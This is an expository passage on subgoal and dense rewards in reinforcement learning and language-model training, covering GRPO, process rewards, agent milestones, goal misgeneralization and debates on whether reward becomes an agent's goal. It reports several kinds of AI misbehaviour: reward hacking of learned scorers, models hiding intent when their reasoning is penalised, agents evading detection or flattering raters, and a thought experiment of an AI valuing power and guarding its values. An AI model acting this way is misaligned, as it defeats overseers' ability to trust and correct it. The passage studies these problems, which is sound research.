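The subgoals a language model proposes can differ from those people choose. Hounwanou and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5, a language model with 14 billion parameters, to plan 20 MiniGrid tasks, and compared its plans with subgoals that people had listed. The plans covered 54.8% of those subgoals on average. A typical plan had eight steps, about five of which matched nothing on the list.

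Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, avoid naming subgoals altogether. They show a vision-language model, which can process both images and text, two images of the task and ask which is closer to the goal. From these choices, a second network learns a score r(s) in the same way as programs learn a reward from people's choices. With σ again as the logistic function, the potential is

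Φ(s) = 0.9 · σ(r(s))

and zero at the end of an episode. This keeps the potential below the reward of 1 for the goal, as the same researchers had advised in their earlier work on the size of potentials. When new answers change the potential, the program recalculates all the shaping rewards in the agent's memory.

They tested the method on seven simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as pressing a button and opening a microwave, with five training runs for each. These are not games, but they present the same difficulty, since the agent earns nothing until it has moved the object to its goal. In all seven tasks, an agent using the method learned faster than one with only this sparse reward, though only slightly faster in two. Adding the learned score directly to the reward, without turning it into a potential, helped in two tasks (opening a window and opening the microwave) but interfered with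 learning in three others.

The model's answers were often poor. It was right in 59.4% of comparisons for the button, 54.7% for the window, and 75.3% for the microwave, while always choosing the same image would be right 49.5% of the time. It did slightly worse than that for the drawer and the door, the two tasks with only a slight gain. In the four tasks from one of the two test collections, it chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the images showed.

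For the button, the model's answers were right 59.4% of the time, and the agent still learned faster than with a detailed reward designed by people. Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could set, and ran each setting 20 times on the door task. The agent learned faster as accuracy rose, with clear gains from about 60%. Even when every answer was wrong, it eventually learned to open the door.

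### Choosing a method for a game

The length of a game affects how much an agent needs subgoal rewards, but whether the agent can learn through self-play may matter more. An agent rewarded only for winning learned to beat a scripted opponent at Dota 2, which takes 20,000 steps per game. In DoorKey, a much smaller puzzle, agents without subgoal rewards solved only 2.3% of episodes. The two results are not directly comparable, because the Dota 2 agent trained on vastly more experience. But in self-play, one side wins every game of Dota 2 and is rewarded for it, while an agent in DoorKey can fail thousands of times in a row and learn nothing. Subgoal rewards are therefore most valuable in single-player games with a long chain of necessary steps.

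The case for AlphaZero's approach is strongest where self-play is available and the program can search ahead with little computation, as in chess and Go. The approach needs no knowledge of subgoals, so a designer's mistakes about them cannot affect it. Search becomes much harder when a game is long, offers thousands of actions and hides part of its state, and OpenAI's team turned to subgoals for a game of this kind.

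Self-play also makes it practical to evolve the weights, since every match tests agents on the true goal. In a single-player game, the success rate can serve the same purpose, but only after some agents start to succeed. When all of them fail, as in BlockedUnlockPickup, they have the same success rate, so it can't be used to select among them.

Designers have to be more careful when they reward events that can happen repeatedly. Fixed bonuses are reasonable for keys, doors and towers, but rewards for gold, survival and steps forward need a limit. For example, the designer can subtract the enemy's reward, as OpenAI did, or use a potential, which takes back the reward if the agent later loses what it gained. A language model that writes rewards for an unfamiliar game may not recognise which events are repeatable, as happened with the program that rewarded every step forward, so it is safer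 to turn its suggestions into potentials.

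## Rewards for intermediate steps in language models

The language models in the last section wrote or supplied rewards for other agents. A language model can also be the agent, and its developers then face the same choice as the designer of a chess program. They can reward only the right answer, or also reward steps toward it.

### One score for thousands of tokens

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, an action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Developers first train the model to imitate a very large amount of text. They can then give it problems with answers that a program can check, such as maths questions with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the program gives a reward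 of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

This reward is very sparse. If a solution is 5,000 tokens long, the first 4,999 receive no reward, and a final score of 0 can't be used to tell whether the mistake was in the second line or the last. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) describes the same difficulty in training on human preferences, where a learned reward model usually scores only complete responses. Its scores for unfinished responses are unreliable because it was trained only on complete ones. The paper instead proposes dividing the final score among the parts of the response with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain according to what each member contributed. The shares add up to the final score, so only the timing of the reward changes.

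The outcome reward still works better for language models than it did for the untrained agent in the 20-step task. A language model has already learned a lot from text, so it may solve a hard problem once in twenty attempts before reinforcement learning starts. This is often enough for it to learn from its successes.

### Eight attempts at the same problem

A common training method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, often eight, and the program compares their rewards:

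advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Training then makes every token of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO uses the group's average as the baseline, so it doesn't need a critic.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often with hard problems. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts fails all eight 66% of the time, and a model that succeeds in 1% fails all eight 92% of the time.

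Now suppose the developer adds a bonus for reaching a subgoal. In each group below, three attempts reach the subgoal but fail the task. In the last three rows, one more attempt reaches the subgoal and completes the task.

| Group | Bonus | Advantage if the attempt succeeds | If it reaches only the subgoal | If it reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fail | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| All fail | 0.001 | – | 1.29 | −0.77 |
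| All fail | 0.1 | – | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| One succeeds | 0 | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| One succeeds | 0.1 | 2.62 | −0.21 | −0.50 |
| One succeeds | 1 | 1.98 | 0.54 | −0.90 |

When all the attempts fail, the whole update comes from the bonus, and the bonus's size makes no difference because the standard deviation shrinks with it. A bonus of 0.001 has the same effect as one of 0.1, just as any positive bonus was enough to break a tie for the planner with a short lookahead. Once one attempt succeeds, a small bonus hardly matters, but a bonus as large as the outcome reward still encourages attempts that reached the subgoal and then failed.

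The same thing happens when all eight attempts succeed. If three of them also picked up an optional bonus, their advantage is again 1.29, and training pushes the model towards the bonus at full strength. A model that always wins at chess would learn from such groups to win with the queen captured, however small the bonus. The earlier bound on how much winning probability a bonus can cost therefore doesn't carry over directly. It assumes a fixed exchange rate between bonuses and wins, and GRPO sets a new rate for every group. (Some versions leave out the division by the standard deviation. The size of the bonus then matters again, but when all attempts fail, the update still comes entirely from the bonus.)

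*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) describes a case where the nominal sizes of the rewards are misleading. Agents that operate a computer receive +1 for success, −1 for failure and a bonus, with a weight of 0.1, for using certain tools. After normalisation, the outcome contributes only about 0.07 to the advantage at each step, so the bonus is larger wherever the agent earns it.

### Grading the reasoning or only the answer

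Before GRPO became common, researchers had already compared outcome supervision, which gives a model feedback only on its final answer, with process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of its reasoning. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using grade-school maths problems. The two methods produced similar error rates in the final answers, and outcome supervision needed less labelling. But a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and reducing such cases required either process supervision or a learned reward model that imitated it. Their best methods cut the share of correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

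In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage on harder problems. They had people label about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, and trained a process reward model on these labels to estimate whether each step was right. They then generated up to 1,860 solutions per problem with a language model and used the process reward model to select the best one. The selected solution had the right answer for 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% when they used a reward model trained on final answers.

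Lightman and colleagues used the step scores to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Training is a much harder test of a scorer. A scorer that overrates some kinds of bad solution will sometimes choose one, but a model trained to maximize its scores can learn to produce them.

DeepSeek did not use process reward models, which learn to score intermediate steps, to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In its 2025 report on the model, it listed them among its unsuccessful attempts and described three difficulties. It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned scorer leads to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing the task better, so developers have to keep retraining the scorer.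 DeepSeek concluded that process reward models are good for ranking finished answers, but that their benefits in large-scale training did not justify the extra computation. It instead used the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO with simple rules that checked the answer and its format.

DeepSeek published no figures for this comparison and added that its failure did not rule out the approach. Its last two objections are also weaker where a program can directly check a step, such as whether an agent has picked up an object. Some laboratories have another reason to avoid rewarding the reasoning text itself. According to *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025), OpenAI found that penalising signs of misbehaviour in a model's reasoning mostly taught the model to hide its intent.

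### Rewarding a step for the progress it makes

A step can be correct and still be useless, such as restating the problem. In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur and colleagues proposed scoring a step by how much it changes the probability of reaching the right answer. A language model can complete the unfinished solution many times, and the fraction of correct completions estimates this probability. If 6 of 20 completions are correct before a step and 12 of 20 after it, the step's score is 0.3. With only 20 completions, this estimate is very noisy, and making many more at every step takes a lot of computation. Setlur and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the probability.

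Suppose that a model starts a problem with a 30% chance of solving it and then takes four steps:

| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a useful substitution | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| Restates the equation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Makes an algebra mistake | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Gives a wrong answer | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The progress scores add up to −0.3. Rewarding the chance of success itself, instead of the change in it, would treat a high chance of success as progress. Restating the equation ten times would then earn 7, compared with 1 for the right answer.

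The progress scores closely resemble potential-based shaping. Adding a given step to a given text always produces the same new text, so a step's progress is the value of the new state minus the value of the old one. This is the shaping formula with γ = 1 and the chance of success as the potential. By the telescoping argument, the scores of a complete solution add up to its final potential minus its initial one. If the initial chance of success is 0.3, the total is 0.7 for a correct answer and −0.3 for a wrong one.

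The final potential here isn't zero, which would normally break the guarantee. But a finished solution's chance of success is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so its final potential equals the outcome reward. Adding the progress scores to the outcome reward therefore doubles the outcome reward and subtracts a constant, which doesn't change which solutions are best.

This argument requires exact probabilities, but a trained network only estimates them. If the network overrates some kind of wrong answer, the model can keep some of the reward for it. The argument also assumes that training credits each step with the progress scores of all later steps. If a step receives credit only for its own progress, the scores no longer cancel, and a promising step that usually leads to a dead end can look better than it is.

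The choice of model that completes the solutions also matters. Every step gets a progress score of about zero if the model is so strong that it solves the problem from any starting point, or so weak that it always fails. Setlur and colleagues recommend using a different model from the one being trained, strong enough to distinguish good steps from bad ones but not so strong that it can recover from any mistake. In their experiments on maths problems, reinforcement learning with progress scores needed five to six times fewer samples than training on outcome scores, and final accuracy was more than six percentage points higher.

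### Scoring moves in chess

Chess is well suited to step scores because programs can estimate the chance of winning after any move. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used such estimates to train the language models Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Each model received a position and a list of the legal moves, wrote out its reasoning, and chose a move. Hwang and colleagues trained the models with GRPO, using eight attempts at each of 19,200 positions from chess puzzles.

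They compared two rewards. The sparse reward was 1 if the move matched the puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise. The dense reward was a separate network's estimate of the probability of winning after the move. That network had learned from 15 billion examples rated by Stockfish. In the position with two moves, the dense reward would be about 0.6 for capturing the queen and 1 for the quiet move. The sparse reward would be 0 for the capture and 1 for the quiet move.

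The dense reward is also a case of conflation, but it does no harm here because every training episode ends after one move. If the estimates are accurate, the model earns the most reward by choosing the move with the best winning chances, which is what the designer wants.

GRPO gives a reason to expect the dense reward to work better. If a position has 30 legal moves and the model chooses among them at random, all eight attempts miss the solution 76% of the time. The model learns nothing about chess from those groups with the sparse reward, but with the dense reward it can still learn that some of the eight moves were worse than others.

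The results mostly confirmed this. The dense reward generally worked better than the sparse one, and Llama and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model failed completely with the sparse reward but improved with the dense one. But every model stopped improving at about 25–30% of the test puzzles, counting only those it solved from the first move to the last. Hwang and colleagues put human experts at 60–80%, and the network that supplied the scores solved 95.4%.

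They suspected that the models knew too little about chess before the training began. To test this, they gave the original models a position and up to five moves, and asked for the resulting position. None of the six models, which included versions trained to follow instructions, got any right. When asked to choose the better of two moves, the versions trained to follow instructions were right 52–54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. They also trained Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's more capable model o3 before reinforcement learning. This did not raise the limit on the models' performance either, and Llama's results got worse.

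Hwang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies what a model already knows and may not be able to supply missing knowledge. That is plausible for their models, but they trained each one for only 150 updates, a single pass through the 19,200 positions. AlphaZero learned chess from the results of its own games alone, so reinforcement learning can supply this kind of knowledge with a suitable program and far more games. The models Hwang and colleagues trained were also small, so the experiment is weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026.

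### Milestones for agents that use tools

Language models increasingly act as agents that visit websites, call software tools or carry out tasks in simulated homes. These tasks often have subgoals that a program can check, which researchers usually call milestones.

In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with ordinary GRPO in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an object. Between 39% and 47% of the attempts reached at least one milestone but failed the task, so they received the same reward as attempts that achieved nothing. GRPO also gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so an action's advantage depended on what happened later. At the peak, more than 40% of the actions repeated in identical situations received a positive advantage in one attempt and a negative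 one in another.

Their method, BEACON, divides each attempt into segments that end at milestones. Every action in a completed segment earns a step reward that depends on how soon the milestone follows:

step reward = R · 0.95ᵏ

Here R is the reward for the milestone and k is the number of steps left before it. BEACON compares each step reward with the average reward per step among attempts that reached the same milestone, and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage for the whole attempt.

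The average per step matters because the sum would favour slow attempts. With R = 1, a segment of three steps earns a total of 2.85 and one of ten steps earns 8.03, but the shorter segment averages 0.95 per step and the longer one only 0.80. If only these two are compared, the mean of their averages is 0.88, so the advantages of the individual steps add up to +0.22 in the shorter segment and −0.74 in the longer one.

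The table shows success rates for two sizes of Qwen2.5. ScienceWorld simulates experiments, and WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Tasks | 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5B, BEACON | 7B, GRPO | 7B, BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, all | 72.8% | 91.4% | 77.6% | 94.5% |
| ALFWorld, long tasks only | 53.5% | 92.9% | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| ScienceWorld | 21.1% | 45.3% | 49.1% | 64.3% |
| WebShop | 56.8% | 75.6% | 66.1% | 79.7% |

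The gains in ALFWorld were largest on long tasks, as the theory of exploration and credit assignment predicts. They also depended on the choice of milestones. When the researchers placed the milestones at random points, the smaller model completed 74.2% of ALFWorld tasks, hardly more than with GRPO. When they removed half of the real milestones, it still completed 82.8%.

In ALFWorld a program can simply check whether the agent has picked up an object, but real websites rarely offer such clear signals. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study from Google DeepMind, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the subgoals for web tasks and to check whether the agent had reached them. They trained a second network to predict progress P as a number between 0 and 1, and added a multiple of its change to the outcome reward:

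r + α · [P(next state) − P(current state)]

With these rewards, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model completed 43.0% of 165 test tasks. Without them, the same training method levelled off at about 35%, or about 13 fewer tasks.

The formula is a difference of potentials, but it omits the discount factor and doesn't set the final potential to zero, so the agent keeps its progress reward even when an attempt fails. The researchers acknowledge that practical methods like theirs lack the strict guarantee. The harm is limited because the progress rewards in an attempt total at most α before discounting.

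In their check of the subgoals, about 21% of the attempts that completed every subgoal still failed the task, and about 40% of the successful attempts had skipped at least one. Like capturing the queen, completing these subgoals usually goes with success but is neither sufficient nor necessary for it, so some caution is needed.

### When step rewards make an agent worse

Rewards for sensible-looking steps can also do harm. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained agents to handle airline customers' requests, such as cancelling a reservation. They gave a reward of 1 for a tool call that exactly matched the known solution, 0.3 for looking something up, and 0.1 for other changes to the database. A model with 30 billion parameters passed 58% of its tests before training, 54% after training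 with these rewards, and 68% after training only on outcomes.

Modecrua and colleagues analysed 5,952 attempts by an agent and found that looking things up was equally common in successes and failures, at 50.1% and 50.0%. The agent was therefore earning 0.3 for something that had no bearing on the result. It was also earning 0.1 for database changes that were not part of the solution, which were more common in failures. The researchers set the first reward to 0 and the second to −0.1, and also changed how they combined step and outcome rewards. The agent then passed 69.5% of its tests.

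However, this comparison is weaker evidence for step rewards than it appears. Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of the gap between 54% and 68% to a difference in learning rate. An earlier version with only outcome rewards also scored 54%, so other training changes mattered as much as the rewards. The final improvement from 68% to 69.5% is three more successes in 200 test conversations, which could easily be chance.

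Other experiments also had mixed results. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) used PPO to train agents on TextWorld, a collection of text adventures. The agents' success rate was 41% with outcome rewards alone, and 29% and 58% with two denser versions of the reward. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that rewards for each turn speed up training, but that the results depend heavily on the learning algorithm. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) reports that in a simpler task, where the agent searches once and then answers, credit for each turn led to more accurate answers than a single outcome reward.

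BEACON provides the clearest sign that an agent can learn to reach milestones without learning to complete the task. When Wang, Yan and colleagues removed the part of the advantage that depends on final success, the smaller model's success rate in ALFWorld fell from 91.4% to 23.4%, compared with 72.8% for ordinary GRPO. They explain that milestone rewards alone can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. In WebShop, where reaching the milestones nearly completes the task, the same change reduced success only from 75.6% to 67.9%.

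Their explanation fits the difference between the two tasks, but the formula suggests another possible cause. BEACON compares the steps in a segment only with those of other attempts that reached the same milestone, so without the outcome part, nothing in the comparison directly favours attempts that reach a milestone over attempts that miss it. The result shows that this method needs the outcome reward, but not how much of the failure came from pursuing milestones for their own sake.

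*OpenReward* (2025) describes a model that learned to judge long answers and could search for evidence first. The model searched too much when it was rewarded for using tools whether or not its final judgement was right, and too little when it was rewarded only for the judgement. The solution was to reward tool use only when the final judgement was correct.

*Screenshots or Tools?* gives a tool bonus even if the attempt fails. The agent earns the bonus only once per attempt for each distinct call, and only if the call runs successfully and does more than read information. This turns a repeatable subgoal into a set of one-time subgoals, although the agent could still collect many bonuses by making many different calls. *MileGPO* (2026) looks for milestones in the agent's own successful attempts and tries to filter out events that only coincide with success, such as the lookups in the airline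 tasks.

Making step rewards conditional on success is the safest of these methods, because an agent can't earn anything by completing steps and then failing the task. But if all eight attempts in a group fail, none of them earns a step reward, and GRPO again has nothing to learn from. Step rewards therefore can't help the agent find its first success, which is when it most needs help.

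## Whether trained agents come to pursue the subgoal itself

The theorems about subgoal rewards describe the policy with the highest return under the training reward. Training instead produces a network that earned a high return in the situations it encountered. Several quite different policies may perform equally well in those situations and differ in performance only when the situation changes. The agent can therefore learn to pursue the wrong thing even when the reward function is exactly right, which makes this a separate problem from the conflation of means and ends that Marklund and colleagues studied.

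### Three agents that play alike

Suppose an agent earns 1 for a win and 0.3 for capturing the queen. After long training it wins most of its games and takes the queen whenever it safely can. It might pursue wins and treat queens as a means. It might pursue queens for their own sake. Or it might pursue reward, and do whatever it expects to bring the most. (To pursue something, here, is to act capably towards it in new situations. Nothing follows about feelings or conscious aims.)

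A designer could tell the three apart by changing the game after training.

| Changed game | Pursues wins | Pursues queens | Pursues reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing the queen loses at once; rewards stay the same | Leaves the queen | Takes the queen | Takes the queen only if its chance of winning is otherwise below 0.3 |
| Ordinary rules, but resigning earns 10 | Plays on | Plays on | Resigns |

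Both tests work only if the agent understands the change. An agent that has never seen the new rule may take the queen because it doesn't know that doing so loses the game. In that case, the designer learns little about its goal. The agent must also not learn during the test, or it will adapt to the change.

In training, the three agents earn different amounts only in unusual positions. In the position with two moves, the agent that pursues queens gets 0.9 for the capture, and the others get 1 for the quiet move. If one game in fifty contains such a position, chasing queens lowers the average reward by only 0.002 per game, which is a weak training signal. Without the bonus, the capture would earn 0.4 less than the quiet move, lowering the average by 0.008 per game. So a bonus too small to change the best policy still removes three quarters of the reward difference that discourages chasing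 queens. With a bonus of 0.5, the capture earns more than the quiet move, so training corrects the agent that pursues wins instead.

### Collecting keys that open nothing

An experiment suggests that an agent can come to pursue a subgoal itself even when the designer leaves out the bonus for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with PPO in mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and nothing for picking up keys.

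The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and an agent that went after every key it could find did well. The researchers then put the trained agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, at the top of the screen, while a chest remained unopened.

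Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a different goal. They suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because it gets keys more often than it opens chests, which makes keys a denser signal that correlates with the reward. If so, the agent picked out the subgoal without the designer's help.

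Collecting surplus keys did modest harm. It mostly delayed the last chest, which lowers the discounted return but not the number of chests opened, except when the inventory held the agent up. The researchers also concede that other goals might explain their agents' behaviour. A habit of heading for any visible key would look much the same as a goal of owning keys. The experiment had no comparison group that earned a bonus per key, so it can't show whether a bonus would have made the attachment to keys stronger.

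### How many exceptions training needs

If the problem is that keys and chests go together in training, the obvious remedy is to include mazes where they don't. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent was trained to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that even agents trained with coins only in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere in it.

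Over-collecting keys was harder to prevent. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the task with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. With ordinary training, the agents over-collected keys until about 10% of the mazes had more keys than chests. The percentage needed evidently depends on the task, since in another task, where a mouse had to reach cheese that usually lay on a dish, putting the cheese elsewhere in 1% of cases was enough.

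They also proved that an agent can learn the wrong goal even if the two goals call for different behaviour in a few training levels. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of these levels, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α on average. In practice, training stops within some distance ε of the best possible return, so if α is no larger than ε, it can stop at the wrong policy. The theorem shows only that this can happen. How likely it is depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

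Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend choosing training levels by regret, which is how far the agent's return in a level falls short of the best possible. An agent that hoards keys has high regret in mazes with few chests, so the program gives it more of those mazes. In theory, an agent that comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of levels. Computing regret requires the best possible return for each level. When the program calculated this exactly, the strongest version of the method worked at every nonzero share of few-chest mazes the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000. When the program estimated it from the agent's own best attempts, the same version did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests mazes, because an agent rarely opens all three chests by luck.

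The method corrects an agent that has learned the wrong lesson from its reward, but if the reward itself is faulty, as a subgoal reward may be, it trains the agent to follow that reward more closely. This is because regret is a shortfall in the training reward, which the paper assumes is right in the exceptional cases. If the agent earns 0.5 for taking a queen, the method will look for positions in which the training reward favours taking a queen and the agent fails to do so, and train it repeatedly on those.

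### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training usually doesn't produce the third agent, the one that pursues reward. Many people who discuss reinforcement learning assume that it does.

The argument's premise is that a reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. When a person eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens thoughts such as "the shop is nearby" and "my friends are good company". It would strengthen the thought "this will be rewarding" only if the person had been thinking it. Likewise, if a designer rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin, the presses strengthen the parts of the network that recognise rubbish and move it. The robot may later work out that the button exists, but it has no history of acting for the sake of the button,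 and so no apparent reason to start.

Turner rejects two common replies. One is that reinforcement learning provably converges on the policy with the highest return. The proofs require an agent to explore thoroughly, and a capable agent can decline to explore, as a sensible person can decline an addictive drug. The other is that training selects agents for high reward. But it selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish ending up in the bin. And evolution selected people for leaving descendants without making that their main aim.

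This offers limited reassurance about the chess agents. Before an agent is rewarded for capturing a queen, it presumably recognizes that the queen can be taken. If rewards work as Turner describes, the bonus strengthens that recognition, so training is more likely to produce an agent that pursues queens and less likely to produce one that pursues reward.

Turner has since narrowed the claim. In November 2022, Turner withdrew the statement that reward reinforces the computations before it, because it isn't true of these methods in general. The essay now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the claim to methods such as PPO that adjust a policy directly and don't learn a model of the world. The essay argues from how the algorithms work and reports no experiments.

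The strongest objection came from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on the essay. He argued that once a system understands its situation well, it will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task, and that training will favour whatever earns more. Incomplete exploration would keep the agent pursuing the task itself only if the reward matched the task almost perfectly. Lukas Finnveden added that it often doesn't, because when people rate the results, an agent can nearly always score a little higher by working out what will please the rater.

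Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that a small advantage in reward doesn't necessarily determine which policy training produces, because training also favours some policies for other reasons, such as penalties on large network weights. He would defend only the weaker claim that an agent won't *necessarily* pursue reward. Judging by the arguments alone, that claim seems right to me.

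 Christiano's objection has most force where reward and task diverge often, as they do with an oversized queen bonus.

### Shaping an agent to value diamonds

If rewards build habits of thought and don't state a goal, a designer might use subgoal rewards precisely to instil an attachment. Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, tells a story in which this works. The aim is an AI that makes many diamonds, a stand-in for a goal that people would actually want. (In the story it is acceptable for the AI to kill everyone, which is one reason to read it as a thought experiment.)

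The AI first learns about the world from recorded data and human demonstrations. Then it earns reward for approaching diamonds, which Turner calls reward shaping. To stop it from learning to like shiny objects in general, the designer replaces the diamonds with sapphires, chairs and white glittering things, and penalises it for approaching those. Later, the AI plays chess games and solves mazes that always have a diamond at the end. The designer also offers it choices between two diamonds for certain, which earns a negative reward, and a 50% chance of five, which earns a positive one. By the time the AI understands its own training, it values diamonds and takes care to keep valuing them.

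Like the randomly placed coins, the decoys separate the intended goal from similar ones. But even in Turner's story, the AI ends up with several goals. It values making diamonds, but also being near them, seeing them, winning games and, weakly, reward itself. It also values power for its own sake, because gaining power helped in so many tasks. Power was never rewarded directly, just as Langosco and colleagues never rewarded keys directly. The story doesn't guarantee that the AI would choose diamonds if these goals conflicted, and Turner lists how the diamond goal would keep its influence alongside the others as an open question.

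The proposal assumes that what a network learns early shapes what it learns later, so that a network which already values diamonds builds on that value. A commenter questioned whether this holds for very large networks, where each update changes the weights only slightly and the order of training may matter much less. The commenter allowed that larger networks also train on more data, which might restore the effect.

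### Stopping too early or too late

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) considers another kind of agent, which makes plans and judges them by a learned value function. He expects future human-level AI to work roughly like this, as he thinks the brain does. The reward arrives after such an agent acts, so its learned values decide what it does. For example, many people refuse an addictive drug even though taking it would be highly rewarding. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward function to match their values.

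Further training brings the value function closer to the reward function, and Byrnes sees danger both in stopping early and in continuing. If training stops early, the agent keeps rough associations that depend on what it happened to learn first. If training continues, the agent fits the reward so closely that it exploits every mistake in it. A chess agent given a bonus for capturing the queen has a problem in both cases. Early on, it may value captures because they usually precede wins, and later because they earn the bonus. If the agent is rewarded only for the outcome, more training fixes the problem, since in chess that reward contains no mistake.

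Byrnes also argues that nearly all current reward functions are flawed because they depend only on visible behaviour. A penalty for lying is then indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught, and he expects capable agents to learn to avoid detection. Human compassion seems to work differently, because people feel bad about suffering they only think about. He would like to find rewards that respond to an agent's thoughts in a similar way, but says he has no finished design.

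One commenter on his article thinks the search is unnecessary. The commenter proposes giving the agent a utility of 1 − e^(−aw) for resources w, where a sets its aversion to risk, so that it prefers a modest guaranteed amount to a gamble on seizing everything. With a = 1, a guaranteed 2 units have a utility of 0.86, while an 80% chance of unlimited resources has an expected utility of at most 0.80. The agent's other values would then matter much less. But the original problem remains, because training might instil something that only resembles risk aversion.

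None of this is an experimental result, and one experiment limits how widely it applies. Langosco and colleagues found that the value estimates of the agent that ran past the coin were highest just before the end wall, where the coin had always been. When they made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, so the goal it pursued was not the one its value function rated highest. PPO trains a value function but doesn't use it to choose moves, whereas the planners in Byrnes's analysis do.

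### Experiments that vary the density of reward

Recent experiments come close to testing whether denser rewards make agents more likely to pursue subgoals for their own sake, but most measure the agents' success instead.

*ERA* (2025) trained agents that see images and carry out household tasks, then tested them on unfamiliar ones. The agents succeeded in 46% of tasks with outcome rewards alone, 49% with subgoal rewards added, and 60% with a further reward for good behaviour along the way. In shorter manipulation tasks, the same additions raised success only from 41.7% to 43.8%. So subgoal rewards did not make these agents perform worse in new settings. But an agent that pursued the subgoals for their own sake could still have scored well if the new tasks needed the same subgoals.

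Studies differ on whether sparse or dense rewards should come first. In *From Sparse to Dense* (2025), agents that began with sparse rewards and moved to dense ones did best at reaching unseen goal positions in a maze. *AtomicRL* (2026) instead fades out dense rewards as it trains a robot arm, because lasting extra rewards may dilute the signal for success and turn the agent towards local gains. With one of the two training algorithms it tested, rewards for completed subtasks worked better than denser rewards for continuous progress. The pursuit of local gains is a plausible explanation, but success rates alone can't confirm it.

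*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures what agents pursue by training them to reach objects with certain colours and shapes, sometimes in two stages, and then rating how strongly they favour each feature. Agents trained on a greater variety of features pursued more goals. A feature that was part of the goal in both stages had a much higher rating than one that was part of the goal only in the second, and it lowered the rating of the second goal's other feature.

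Extending this result to chess is a guess, because a colour is not a subgoal. If it holds, an agent rewarded first for capturing queens and later only for winning may keep pursuing queens for their own sake, even though it finishes training on the right reward, because capturing queens still goes with winning in the second stage. Researchers could test this directly with little effort by training two groups of agents in the maze with keys and chests, one with a bonus for each key, and counting the surplus keys that each group collects afterwards.

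### The dispute over dense feedback

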